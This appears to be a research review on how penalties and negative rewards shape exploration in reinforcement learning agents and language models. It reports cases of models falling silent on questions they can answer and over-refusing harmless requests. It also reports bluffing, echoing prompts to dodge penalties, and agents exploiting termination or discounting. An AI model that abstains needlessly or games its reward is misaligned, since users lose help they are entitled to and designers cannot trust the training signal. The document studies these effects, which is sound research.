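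Go-Explore went much further by changing how the agent explores. It keeps an archive of places it has reached and the best route to each. It repeatedly picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and then takes random actions for up to 100 steps, adding any new places it finds. When it has two routes to the same place, it keeps the one with the higher score, but a route that loses points still enters the archive if it leads somewhere new. Small losses therefore make the agent choose better routes without discouraging it from exploring.

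This first phase visited all 255 rooms and found routes worth 70,264 points on average. The routes were fixed sequences of moves that would fail if the timing changed. In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues trained neural networks with PPO, starting near the end of a successful route and moving the starting point back as the network improved. This worked with shorter routes but not with the full-length ones. The resulting agents averaged 59,494 points, and their best game reached 107,363. For comparison, Keramati and colleagues cite human scores between 3,662 and 47,821.

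The table compares Go-Explore with other agents, using the figures that Guo and colleagues collected.

| Agent | Average score | Frames of training | Help beyond the screen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND, a novelty bonus | −3 | 16 billion | none |
| PPO with a bonus for rarely visited places | 0 | 3.2 billion | agent's location |
| NGU | 8,400 | 35 billion | none |
| Guo and colleagues' agent | 12,446 | 3.2 billion | agent's location |
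| Agent57 | 18,756 | 100 billion | none |
| Go-Explore | 59,494 | over 8.2 billion | location, room map and a resettable game |

The first two rows show that an exploration bonus is not always enough, although it restored learning in MysteryPath. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that agents use up the bonus along a route and then cannot return to the end of that route, or that random actions divert them on the way.

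Guo's agent also keeps old routes, including ones with negative scores, and earns a small reward for following them. When it leaves a stored route or explores beyond the end of one, its reward is zero even if the game deducts points. This design removes most of the penalties from exploration but still uses the game's score to choose which routes to repeat.

Go-Explore's success in Pitfall depended on help that other agents did not have. When it was not given its location and room number, it reached about 22 rooms and found no treasure. It also explored a version of the game with no randomness, which it could reset to any earlier point. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that if a busy road behaves identically every time, the agent can find a way to run between the cars and will prefer that to a longer but safe bridge. The route then fails as soon as the traffic varies.

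## Do negative rewards ever widen exploration?

The early Pitfall agents stopped moving because some moves lost points and standing still lost none. If standing still had also lost points, they would have had a reason to move. Several experiments use penalties of this kind, and in some of them agents explore more under negative rewards than under positive ones.

### Subtracting a constant from every reward

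*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies the effect of adding a constant b to every reward. If the task never ends, the constant adds b + γb + γ²b + …, or b/(1 − γ), to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. But learning changes, because an agent's value estimates usually start near zero whatever the rewards are.

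Take two Q-learning agents. One receives the original rewards and starts with all its estimates at −b/(1 − γ). The other receives the shifted rewards and starts at zero, so each of its estimates Q′ equals the first agent's estimate Q plus b/(1 − γ). After the same move, its target is

r + b + γ max Q′ = r + γ max Q + b/(1 − γ)

The second agent's target and estimate both differ from the first agent's by the same amount, so the two agents make the same correction and rank the actions identically at every step. With b = −1 and γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward has the same effect as starting every estimate at +100.

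Subtracting 1 from every reward favours untried actions if all estimates start at 0. Suppose the agent makes a move that would otherwise give a reward of 0. It receives −1, and at a learning rate of 0.3 the estimate for that move falls from 0 to −0.3. The untried moves still have estimates of 0, so an agent that always picks the move with the highest estimate tries one of them next. If 1 were added instead, the first estimate would rise to 0.3 and the agent would keep repeating its first move, so the positive reward would cause the narrow behaviour. The step penalty of 0.1 in Jueng's grid has a similar but milder effect, since it makes moves the agent has already tried look slightly worse than new ones.

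An exploration bonus works differently, because the agent receives it only after reaching something new. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never make that first visit. In their tests on MountainCar and small navigation grids, a standard novelty bonus made a DQN agent perform worse than plain DQN. The bonus starts out positive everywhere, so it acts like a positive constant added to the reward. When Sun and colleagues subtracted enough to keep the bonus at or below zero, the agent outperformed plain DQN.

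Shifting rewards by −0.5 without any bonus also improved DQN on these tasks. In mazes up to ten cells across with a single reward of +1 at the goal, a negative shift, a bonus for rarely visited cells and plain random exploration did about equally well. In mazes 15 and 20 cells across, agents needed the shift or the bonus to learn efficiently.

Some common reward schemes differ only by a constant, although one looks like a prize and the other like a punishment. For example, a simulated robot arm can get +1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, or 0 and −1, which is the same scheme with one point subtracted. Sun and colleagues found that the arm learned far more slowly with the positive version. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* compares two MountainCar reward schemes that are also one point apart. With +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, a car in an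 unusually deep valley learned faster if the experimenters sometimes returned it to the start. With 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, these resets hardly mattered. The researchers attribute this to the signal that the penalty provides at every step. At their γ of 0.98, the penalty is also equivalent to keeping the +1 reward and starting the value estimates 50 points higher. They tuned each version separately, with a learning rate 40 times higher under the penalty, so the constant may not explain the whole difference.

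On the grid tasks, negative shifts between −1 and −2.5 helped, but much larger ones slowed learning because the agent spent too long trying everything. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recorded data can't test its optimistic estimates. A positive shift, which makes the agent avoid actions missing from the data, worked better than a negative one in that setting.

With a neural network, the argument also depends on estimates for unvisited situations staying near their starting values while those for visited ones fall. Sun and colleagues call this a mild assumption. It seems to fail in the island task of Mani and colleagues, where penalties near the water also lowered the estimates for safe cells inland.

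### When the agent can end the episode

The equivalence fails if the agent can end the episode. No future value follows an ending, so the shifted agent's target there is r + b, but the two agents would match only if it were r + b/(1 − γ). On the original scale, the shifted agent behaves as if every ending came with an extra reward of −γb/(1 − γ), which is 99 points for b = −1 and γ = 0.99.

In MountainCar and the mazes, this extra reward does no harm, because reaching the goal is the only way to finish. Suppose a maze also has a pit, where falling in gives −10 and reaching the goal gives +10, and the designer subtracts one point from every reward. An agent beside the pit then does best to jump in if the goal is more than 21 steps away. Without the constant, it should walk to the goal from any distance. This is termination bias again, caused by the same shift that encourages the agent to explore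 the maze.

A designer can restore the equivalence by giving finished episodes a value of b/(1 − γ) instead of zero, as if the penalty continued forever. Another option is to choose a constant that brings the average reward close to zero, so that ending an episode is roughly neutral. This may have contributed to the largest gain that Sun and colleagues report. In the Humanoid task, a simulated robot runs until it falls or time runs out, and good agents earn about 5 points per step. Subtracting 5 from every reward raised final performance by 60%, and adding 5 lowered it. Because falling ends the episode, the constant changed the value of falling as well as the starting estimates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

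### One update of a policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so optimistic estimates do not explain how penalties affect them. A typical policy gives each action i a score zᵢ and chooses it with a probability πᵢ proportional to the exponential of that score, a rule known as softmax. After the agent takes action a and receives return R, REINFORCE with a step size of η changes the scores by

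Δz = ηR(1 − πₐ) for the chosen action a, and Δzᵢ = −ηRπᵢ for every other action i

A positive return raises the chosen action's score and lowers all the others. A negative return does the reverse.

Suppose a policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and η = 1. If the agent takes A and receives +1, the policy concentrates on A, and the probabilities become 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. If it receives −1 instead, the policy becomes more even, with probabilities of 0.32, 0.43 and 0.26.

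But this depends on which action the agent took. The policy's entropy is 1.03 before the update, and the maximum, for a uniform policy, is 1.10. The table gives the entropy after the update for each action.

| Action taken | Probability | Entropy after +1 | Entropy after −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.84 |
| Average | | 0.92 | 0.96 |

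A penalty widens this policy only if it follows A, the action the agent takes most often. A penalty after C removes most of the chance that the agent will try C again and shifts it mainly to A, while a reward for C widens the policy. On average, both penalties and rewards lower the entropy slightly. The sign of the reward alone therefore doesn't determine whether a policy widens. A penalty moves probability away from the action it follows, which widens behaviour if the agent already takes that action most often.

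If every action receives −1, the changes to each action's score cancel out on average, so the constant doesn't push these methods towards any particular action. PPO also removes most of the constant, because it compares each action's return with the return its value network predicts.

### Training a language model only on its mistakes

The most direct test of penalties alone comes from language models. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems. A model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program scored each answer +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The researchers updated one version of the model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, so the second version never received a reward for being right.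 They compared both with PPO and with GRPO, a related method that judges each answer against the others for the same problem.

They measured the results with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 depends more on variety, because a model gains nothing by repeating one mistaken solution 256 times. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test problems of MATH, a standard collection, and on AIME 2025, a much harder competition.

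| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Penalising wrong answers alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO did, and the model remained as successful over 256 attempts as it was before training. Rewarding correct answers alone gave similar accuracy but left the model less successful over 256 attempts than before training. Policy entropy stayed close to the untrained model's with penalties alone, fell quickly with rewards alone, and fell by an intermediate amount under PPO and GRPO.

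The gains in variety are smaller than the paper's summary implies. At 256 attempts, the penalised model only tied with the untrained one on MATH and on a third test, where both reached 100%. Its lead on AIME 2025, 53.3% against 46.7%, is a difference of two problems out of 30. The loss of variety from rewarding only correct answers is clearer, since the model trained that way did worse than the untrained one at 256 attempts on all three tests.

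The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in its non-reasoning mode, in which it answers without a long stretch of reasoning first. Training with penalties alone brought it to 94.0% at Pass@1 and 98.0% at Pass@64 on MATH, close to the 94.5% and 97.8% it scores in its reasoning mode. GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Training on correct answers alone did not improve the model, and made it clearly worse on MATH and one other test.

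Zhu and colleagues explain these results by the way the softmax update changes the score of each token (a word or piece of a word). They calculate the update from a token's probability, π, instead of its logarithm, so a penalty lowers the sampled token's score in proportion to π(1 − π). A token with a probability of 0.99, as is common in routine grammar, therefore changes about 25 times less than one with a probability of 0.5, and penalising a wrong answer does little damage to the model's command of language. The scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the increase goes to plausible alternatives. An entropy bonus, by contrast, raises the scores of unlikely tokens even if they make no sense.

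This explains why penalties can be gentle, but not why their effects should differ from those of rewards over the whole of training. The probabilities of all correct and all wrong answers to a problem add up to 1, so making wrong answers less likely also makes correct ones more likely. Penalties and rewards therefore push the model in the same direction when averaged over every answer it could give. The difference must come from learning from only a few sampled answers, or from details of the algorithm.

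Sampling could matter, for example, on a problem that the model already solves every time. Training on correct answers keeps strengthening the particular solutions the model happens to write, at the expense of other correct solutions. Training on wrong answers doesn't change the model, because there are no mistakes to penalise. Zhu and colleagues make this point, and it fits their finding that the model trained on correct answers was the quickest to start solving many problems eight times out of eight. Much of the advantage of penalties may therefore be that they stop changing the model on problems it already solves reliably.

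The reverse may hold for problems that the model never solves. There, penalties move probability from one wrong answer to another, with no correct answers to guide the shift. This could partly explain why performance declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues continued penalty-only training for hundreds of updates. Performance did not decline this way when they trained on all answers but gave correct ones a tenth of the weight. That mixture matched PPO's accuracy on MATH, at 76.6%, and had the highest Pass@256 on AIME, at 56.7%.

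All of these experiments used Qwen models that already had a good deal of mathematical knowledge. Penalties only discourage bad answers, so the method relies on the model already giving good alternatives a reasonable probability. An untrained agent in MysteryPath lacks this prior knowledge.

Later work suggests that the choice of mistakes matters too. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer. They then taught other models, already trained with reinforcement learning, to prefer their own correct solutions to these. This raised the average score over seven tests for all three models, by 2.03% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Three other ways of using wrong answers, including one with ordinary wrong answers as the rejected examples, did not consistently improve on reinforcement learning alone.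 The study measured accuracy, not variety. It also did not test penalties by themselves, because each training example paired a wrong solution with a correct one.

### Penalties for standing still

Designers sometimes penalise inaction directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which a simulated human with an artificial leg had to walk at a requested speed, initially 1.25 metres per second. Each step earned 10 points minus the square of the error in speed, with a small deduction for muscle effort. An agent that stood still therefore earned about 8.4 points per step, and one competitor, Mattias Ljungström, found that his agents settled for standing still.

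He multiplied the speed penalty by 8 and capped it at 12. The table compares the two rewards at the initial target speed, leaving out muscle effort.

| Speed (m/s) | Original reward per step | Ljungström's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | −2.0 |
| 0.25 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| 1.25 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The best speed is the same under both rewards, but a slow shuffle now earns much more than standing still. His final agent averaged about 9,938 of a possible 10,000 points and placed fourth. The change risked teaching agents to fall over, because a fall ended the episode and an agent that could not walk now scored better by falling than by standing. The agents did not learn to do this, probably because even slow movement in the right direction earned points.

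Ljungström also penalised bad postures, such as crossed legs and straight knees. He judged that these penalties helped the agent learn to walk faster but probably kept it from discovering better ways of moving. The penalty for standing still got the agent moving by punishing what it was already doing, whereas the posture penalties may have narrowed its search by ruling out alternatives.

Other teams in the competition also lowered the reward for mediocre behaviour. The third-placed team subtracted 8 from each reward and divided the result by 10, because always-positive rewards had slowed learning significantly. The sixth-placed team first gave a reward of exactly 0 for standing still, then switched to giving −1 for anything below 9.5 on the original scale. This and its other reward changes raised the average score from 8,355 to 9,098 and reduced falls from 36% to 21% of episodes. These comparisons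 show that the new rewards worked better, but not how much of the gain came from the negative values.

A penalty on inaction can also change the optimal policy when it is not what the designer wanted. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to reach a target within six seconds. It earned the main reward only in the final second, and lost points throughout for effort and rough movement. Because discounting makes later penalties smaller, the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

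The researchers added a penalty of 1 whenever the robot moved more slowly than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. This removed the advantage of waiting, but the result is weak evidence about exploration because the robot already knew how to reach the target. To encourage exploration, they gave the robot a positive reward for moving towards the target and removed it once the robot was earning half of the maximum main reward.

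### A free way out

These results suggest the hypothesis that penalties narrow behaviour when the agent can avoid the task without being penalised, and widen it when every untried option looks better than what the agent is doing now.

A negative reward for waiting could widen exploration by countering the hot-stove effect, in which an agent avoids an action after a bad result and so never learns whether it was bad luck. Suppose a greedy agent can wait or go through a door, and both estimates start at 0. It goes through the door once, loses 10 points and, at a learning rate of 0.3, now estimates the door at −3. If waiting gives 0, the estimate for waiting stays at 0 and the agent never tries the door again. If waiting gives −1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate for waiting falls by about 0.3 each time and is below −3 after 11 waits. The agent then tries the door again and can correct its estimate.

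Penalising inaction can cause termination bias, where the agent ends the episode early to avoid further penalties. If the door always leads to a loss of 10 and ends the episode, the agent learns to go through it deliberately. The penalty therefore widens exploration safely only if the designer wants the agent to take the available exits.

Most of the evidence so far fits the hypothesis. The learners that stopped trying, in MysteryPath and in the model that Che and colleagues analysed, had an option that carried no penalty. The car in MountainCar had no such option because every step was penalised, and neither did Zhu's models, because an answer that avoided the problem would count as wrong.

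But these cases, like MysteryPath and MemoryS13, also differ in how often the agent succeeds at the start. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH problems before any training.

Penalising every step in MysteryPath would test whether success collapsed because agents could avoid the penalty. If so, the networks with memory should return to about the 14 to 20% success they reached without any penalty. Success should not rise much further with PPO, which largely cancels a constant penalty, but it might with a value-based method, because the penalty makes the initial value estimates optimistic.

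Adding an option to abstain to Zhu's experiment would allow a similar test. If abstaining gave a reward of 0 and the model were again trained only on its wrong answers, abstaining would be the best policy for any problem it sometimes gets wrong. Under the hypothesis, the variety of its answers would therefore collapse. If abstaining also gave −1, the model should behave much as it did in the original experiment.

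## What do penalties do to language models?

A language model that risks a penalty for a wrong answer can often avoid it by saying that it doesn't know, refusing, stopping early or writing something bland. Zhu's models, which learned mathematics from penalties alone, had none of these options. Other experiments include such an option, so they can show when models use it and whether they use it too much.

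### When "I don't know" is the best answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. The earlier limit on the penalty for a failed attempt, solved for the probability p of success, means that answering beats abstaining only if

p > L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0, a model that maximises its expected score should answer only when its confidence exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 0.5 at L = 1, 0.75 at L = 3 and 0.9 at L = 9. If abstaining earns A points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (A + L)/(1 + L).

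Ordinary test scoring gives no credit for abstaining and no penalty for a wrong answer, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero and a model should always guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason why models state falsehoods with confidence, and they want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, which sets a threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, or 3 points when t = 0.75.

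### Training with three outcomes

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models on factual questions, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It also tested other rewards for abstaining. Setting that reward to −1 gives the usual two-valued reward, which penalises abstaining as much as a wrong answer. The table gives percentages for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents available to the model. The thresholds follow from the formula above.

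| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the model gave half as many wrong answers as with the two-valued reward and lost fewer than 4 points of accuracy. The abstention rule predicts that when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a model should stop answering the questions it would get right 50 to 75% of the time. From the fourth row to the last, abstentions rose by 9.7 points and correct answers fell by 6.1 points, which is 63% of the rise in abstentions. The first increase in the threshold also fits the rule, at 17%, but the middle one gives 13%, where the rule predicts 25 to 50%. These are differences between separately trained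 models, so the agreement is only rough.

A high rate of abstention is not necessarily excessive. After training with the three-valued reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 91% of the time on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, when it had no documents to consult. The same model trained with the two-valued reward answered almost everything and got only 13% right, so abstaining was usually the better choice. The cautious model still answered too often. It was right on 3.6% of the questions and wrong on 5.3%, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

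### Silence about things the model knows

A larger penalty for wrong answers can make a model decline questions that it can answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.34. They trained it with penalties above and below that value, then tested it on 500 new problems.

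| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Abstained after 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the largest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering them would almost certainly have earned more points, so its near-total abstention was a failure of learning.

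The third row shows that a penalty above the break-even value doesn't always have this effect. At 2.93, answering everything lost points at first, but within 40 steps the model's accuracy when it answered had risen past 0.75, and it kept answering. At 9.38, accuracy reached only 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in the other, well short of the 0.90 needed to break even, and the model stopped answering, as in the beginner's trap. Accuracy rose just as much at the smallest penalty, where the model hardly abstained, so most of the rise came from real improvement, not from skipping hard problems.

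Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation on a logic task in which the safe option was to bluff. The model could claim without proof that a statement followed from given rules, which always earned a fixed reward. It could instead claim that the statement did not follow and support this by listing everything that did, which earned more if a checker accepted the list and nothing otherwise. No reward was negative, but GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so earning nothing acts like a penalty when other answers in the group earn the fixed reward.

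The researchers set the reward for a successful attempt so that bluffing was slightly better at the start. In a control, attempts received rewards at random, regardless of quality, with the same average. All four runs with the real checker recovered, and the model ended up giving the honest verdict in 68 to 85% of the cases where bluffing was possible. All four runs with random rewards fell to 1% or less. Both groups started with the same odds, but only the first could earn more by getting better at the task.

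The training schedule also mattered. On a harder version of the task, a model that started with the lower reward for successful attempts fell to between 4 and 15% honesty and had reached at most 47% after 160 steps. Models that first trained with a higher reward stayed at least 67% honest after the researchers cut it to that same level. The designers of the walking robots similarly strengthened penalties gradually.

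But a reward that favours attempts too strongly also causes errors. In a version with computer programs, the model could either label a program correct or label it buggy and supply an input on which it failed. When the reward for a successful bug report was three times the break-even amount, a 3-billion-parameter coding model labelled only 45% of correct programs correct after training, down from 80% before.

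### How hard questions silence easy ones

In their proof, Che and colleagues attribute the effect to parameters that all questions share. They also measured it in trained models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions on which answering everything would lose points overall. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which shows that losses on hard questions had caused the model to almost stop answering easy ones.

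Designers usually add a term that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, but this did not prevent the model from falling silent. Che and colleagues show that the pull of this term shrinks along with the reward signal as the probability of answering approaches zero, so both vanish when they are needed to make the model answer again. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero because a silent model receives no penalties, and a designer watching only that curve would see steady improvement.

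A single run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed just as quickly and stayed silent for about 6,000 steps. Its median probability of answering the easy questions then returned to 1.0. Collapse may thus be temporary, but many designers would have stopped training long before the model recovered.

The training algorithm can also change a penalty's effect without the designer noticing. GRPO commonly subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight sampled replies is an answer and the other seven abstain, the answer's normalised score is +√7 if it is correct and −√7 if it is wrong, however large the penalty. A penalty of 9 then works like a penalty of 1, so answering is rewarded on average when the model is more than 50% likely to be correct, instead of 90%. Once answers are rare, the model therefore learns to answer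 questions on which the designer wanted it to abstain.

This has no effect on Wei's models, whose penalty was already 1. Che and colleagues suggest that those models may also have avoided collapse because answering everything did not lose points on their training data, but that may not be the whole explanation. On CRAG without documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 35% right and 65% wrong after training with the two-valued reward. With the three-valued reward, it answered a third of the questions and got about three quarters of those right. If the training questions were as hard as the test questions, answering everything did lose points, yet the model learned to be selective. Che's models had to choose between answering and refusing with their first token, which may have made it harder to judge a question than in a free-form reply.

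### Charging for the exit

One way to prevent excessive abstention is to penalise it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model did best at refusing unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 for needless abstention gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than a penalty of 0.5. This fits the hypothesis that penalties narrow behaviour when the agent has an option that carries no penalty, though the method requires knowing in advance which questions are answerable. *TIAR* (2026) estimates this from the model's own attempts instead. Abstaining earns 1 point if every attempt fails, loses 1 if every attempt succeeds, and earns 0 if half succeed.

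Che and colleagues train a model to answer every question and report a confidence c. The model abstains only in use, when c is below a chosen threshold. The reward for the reported confidence is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the model gets the highest reward when c equals its true probability of being correct.

On its own, this score could reward a model for becoming less accurate. An honest report on a question with success probability q earns 1 − q(1 − q) on average, which is lowest at q = 0.5, so a model with a 30% chance of being right could raise its score by becoming reliably wrong and admitting it. The researchers add a reward of 2 for correct answers to prevent this. With the combined reward, the share of questions that the small model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

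### A text generator that echoed its prompt

When a task doesn't let a model answer "I don't know", the model may fall back on bland text. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles, with a reward of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 for resembling popular posts. After about 100 steps of an early run, the model wrote the same post all eight times for each article, giving only the title and a link. Because identical posts earn the same reward, comparing them gave the model nothing to learn from.

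Krishnan and Evans added penalties for near-identical posts and repeated phrases to an existing penalty for echoing the prompt. The model then began to echo its prompt, and later its standing instructions. They concluded that the model was avoiding penalties instead of seeking reward, and cut the penalties by 60 to 75%.

Krishnan and Evans inconsistently give 0.85 as both the total penalty that did the harm and the total after a reduction from 2.8. The second version is more plausible, because going from 2.8 to 0.85 is a cut of 70%. The individual penalties listed with the harmful total also add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, and they match the training settings given elsewhere in the paper. Krishnan and Evans recommend keeping total penalties below half the typical positive reward, but even 0.85 is more than the largest typical reward.

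The rule is also doubtful because the algorithm compares posts within a group, so a penalty that applies equally to all of them has no effect. Training favours echoing only if an echo loses fewer points than an original post, and the total penalty doesn't determine that. The case is only weak evidence that stacked penalties caused the echoing, because it is an anecdote about one small model. The researchers also changed the prompts and the training algorithm along the way and ran no controlled comparison.

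### Refusals learned from examples

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Penalties could cause this, but so can imitation alone. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example replies, some of which are refusals of harmful requests. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites earlier work, making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

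*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal after such training to phrases that appear in the harmful examples. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" can signal danger but are routine in database programming, and a model may learn to refuse any request that contains them. Adding harmless examples built around the same phrases reduced over-refusal, and took far fewer examples than using general harmless data. The error resembles the one on Mani's island, where low value estimates spread from the water to safe cells, but here the model learned by copying refusals and received no penalty.

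Wei and colleagues compared the two causes directly. They trained one baseline by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, which was not part of its training, this baseline abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the original model solved 83.0%. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. In this case the examples caused far more needless abstention than the penalty did, although the penalty was only 1.

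The order of training can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned to refuse harmful requests first and to admit ignorance second lost much of their general ability, while models trained in the reverse order kept it.

Measured rates of over-refusal depend on the judge used to identify refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A judge designed for false refusals scored 0.81, one designed for safety tests 0.48, and a widely used classifier 0.60. Developers also tend to train chat models with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so a finished model's refusal rate can't show which of the two is responsible.

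### Penalised tool calls and early stopping

Some language models can call tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Each call takes time and may cost money, so designers sometimes penalise calls. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a call loses c points but raises the chance of a correct answer from q to p. The call is worth making if p − q > c. At c = 0.1, an agent should skip a call that raises its chance from 0.90 to 0.95 and make one that raises it from 0.10 to 0.60. A uniform penalty therefore leaves the best policy on hard tasks unchanged as long as tools help enough. But an agent that has not yet learned to use its tools well might raise its chance only from 0.10 to 0.15, and the penalty would then discourage the practice it needs.

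Reports conflict on whether this happens. OTC, a training method from 2025, penalises tool calls by comparing each attempt with the correct attempt in its group that used the fewest. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that this target shifts as the agent changes, becoming stricter as the agent makes fewer calls. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) says OTC reduces redundant calls without loss of correctness. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy, in one case 14.2% on exact-match answers. But *AdaTIR* proposes a rival method, and it describes the comparison in two different ways. In one, OTC had a limit of three calls and the other methods had a limit of one. In the other, all the methods had the same limit.

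In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a uniform penalty suppresses useful tool calls on hard questions, so they make the penalty depend on difficulty. The agent attempts each question 16 times, at least twice without tools, and d is the share of attempts that fail. A correct attempt keeps a fraction d + (1 − d)ε of its reward, where ε falls below 1 as the attempt uses more calls than necessary. At ε = 0.5, a correct attempt with extra calls keeps half its reward on a question that every attempt solves, but 87.5% on one that only a quarter solve.

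With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of knowledge questions, this method averaged 2.08 calls per question, compared with 2.87 for ordinary GRPO, and its average score for overlap with the correct answer was 51.6, compared with 46.8. On mathematics it was also more accurate than GRPO but made about as many calls. The results show that an agent can make fewer calls and do better, but not that a uniform penalty would have done worse. The comparison included no method with a uniform penalty, and Chen and colleagues also changed how the algorithm weighted individual tokens.

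Models face a similar choice about when to stop reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model end its reasoning at any point for a fixed reward, which the designer can raise to make the model abstain more. The reward alone gives the model no reason to stop early, because it can always reason further and still quit later. It also needs a penalty for continuing, but if the penalty is too large, the model will abandon attempts that would have succeeded. The inaction trap in the *RLVP* experiments is the extreme case of this.

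Even without any penalty in training, an agent can become too reluctant to use tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested prompts that discourage tool use. These prompts reduced calls on easy and hard tasks alike, and with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy fell about 2.5 times as much per call avoided on hard tasks as on easy ones.

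## Which models of fear and anxiety are built from reinforcement learning?

Some researchers build a fear signal into an artificial agent, usually to stop it from repeating disasters. Others use reinforcement learning to describe how anxious people and animals behave. Either kind of model explains caution only if the caution follows from something else in the model. If the designer wrote the caution in, or estimated its strength from the behaviour being described, the model can measure caution but not explain its source.

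### Forgetting disasters

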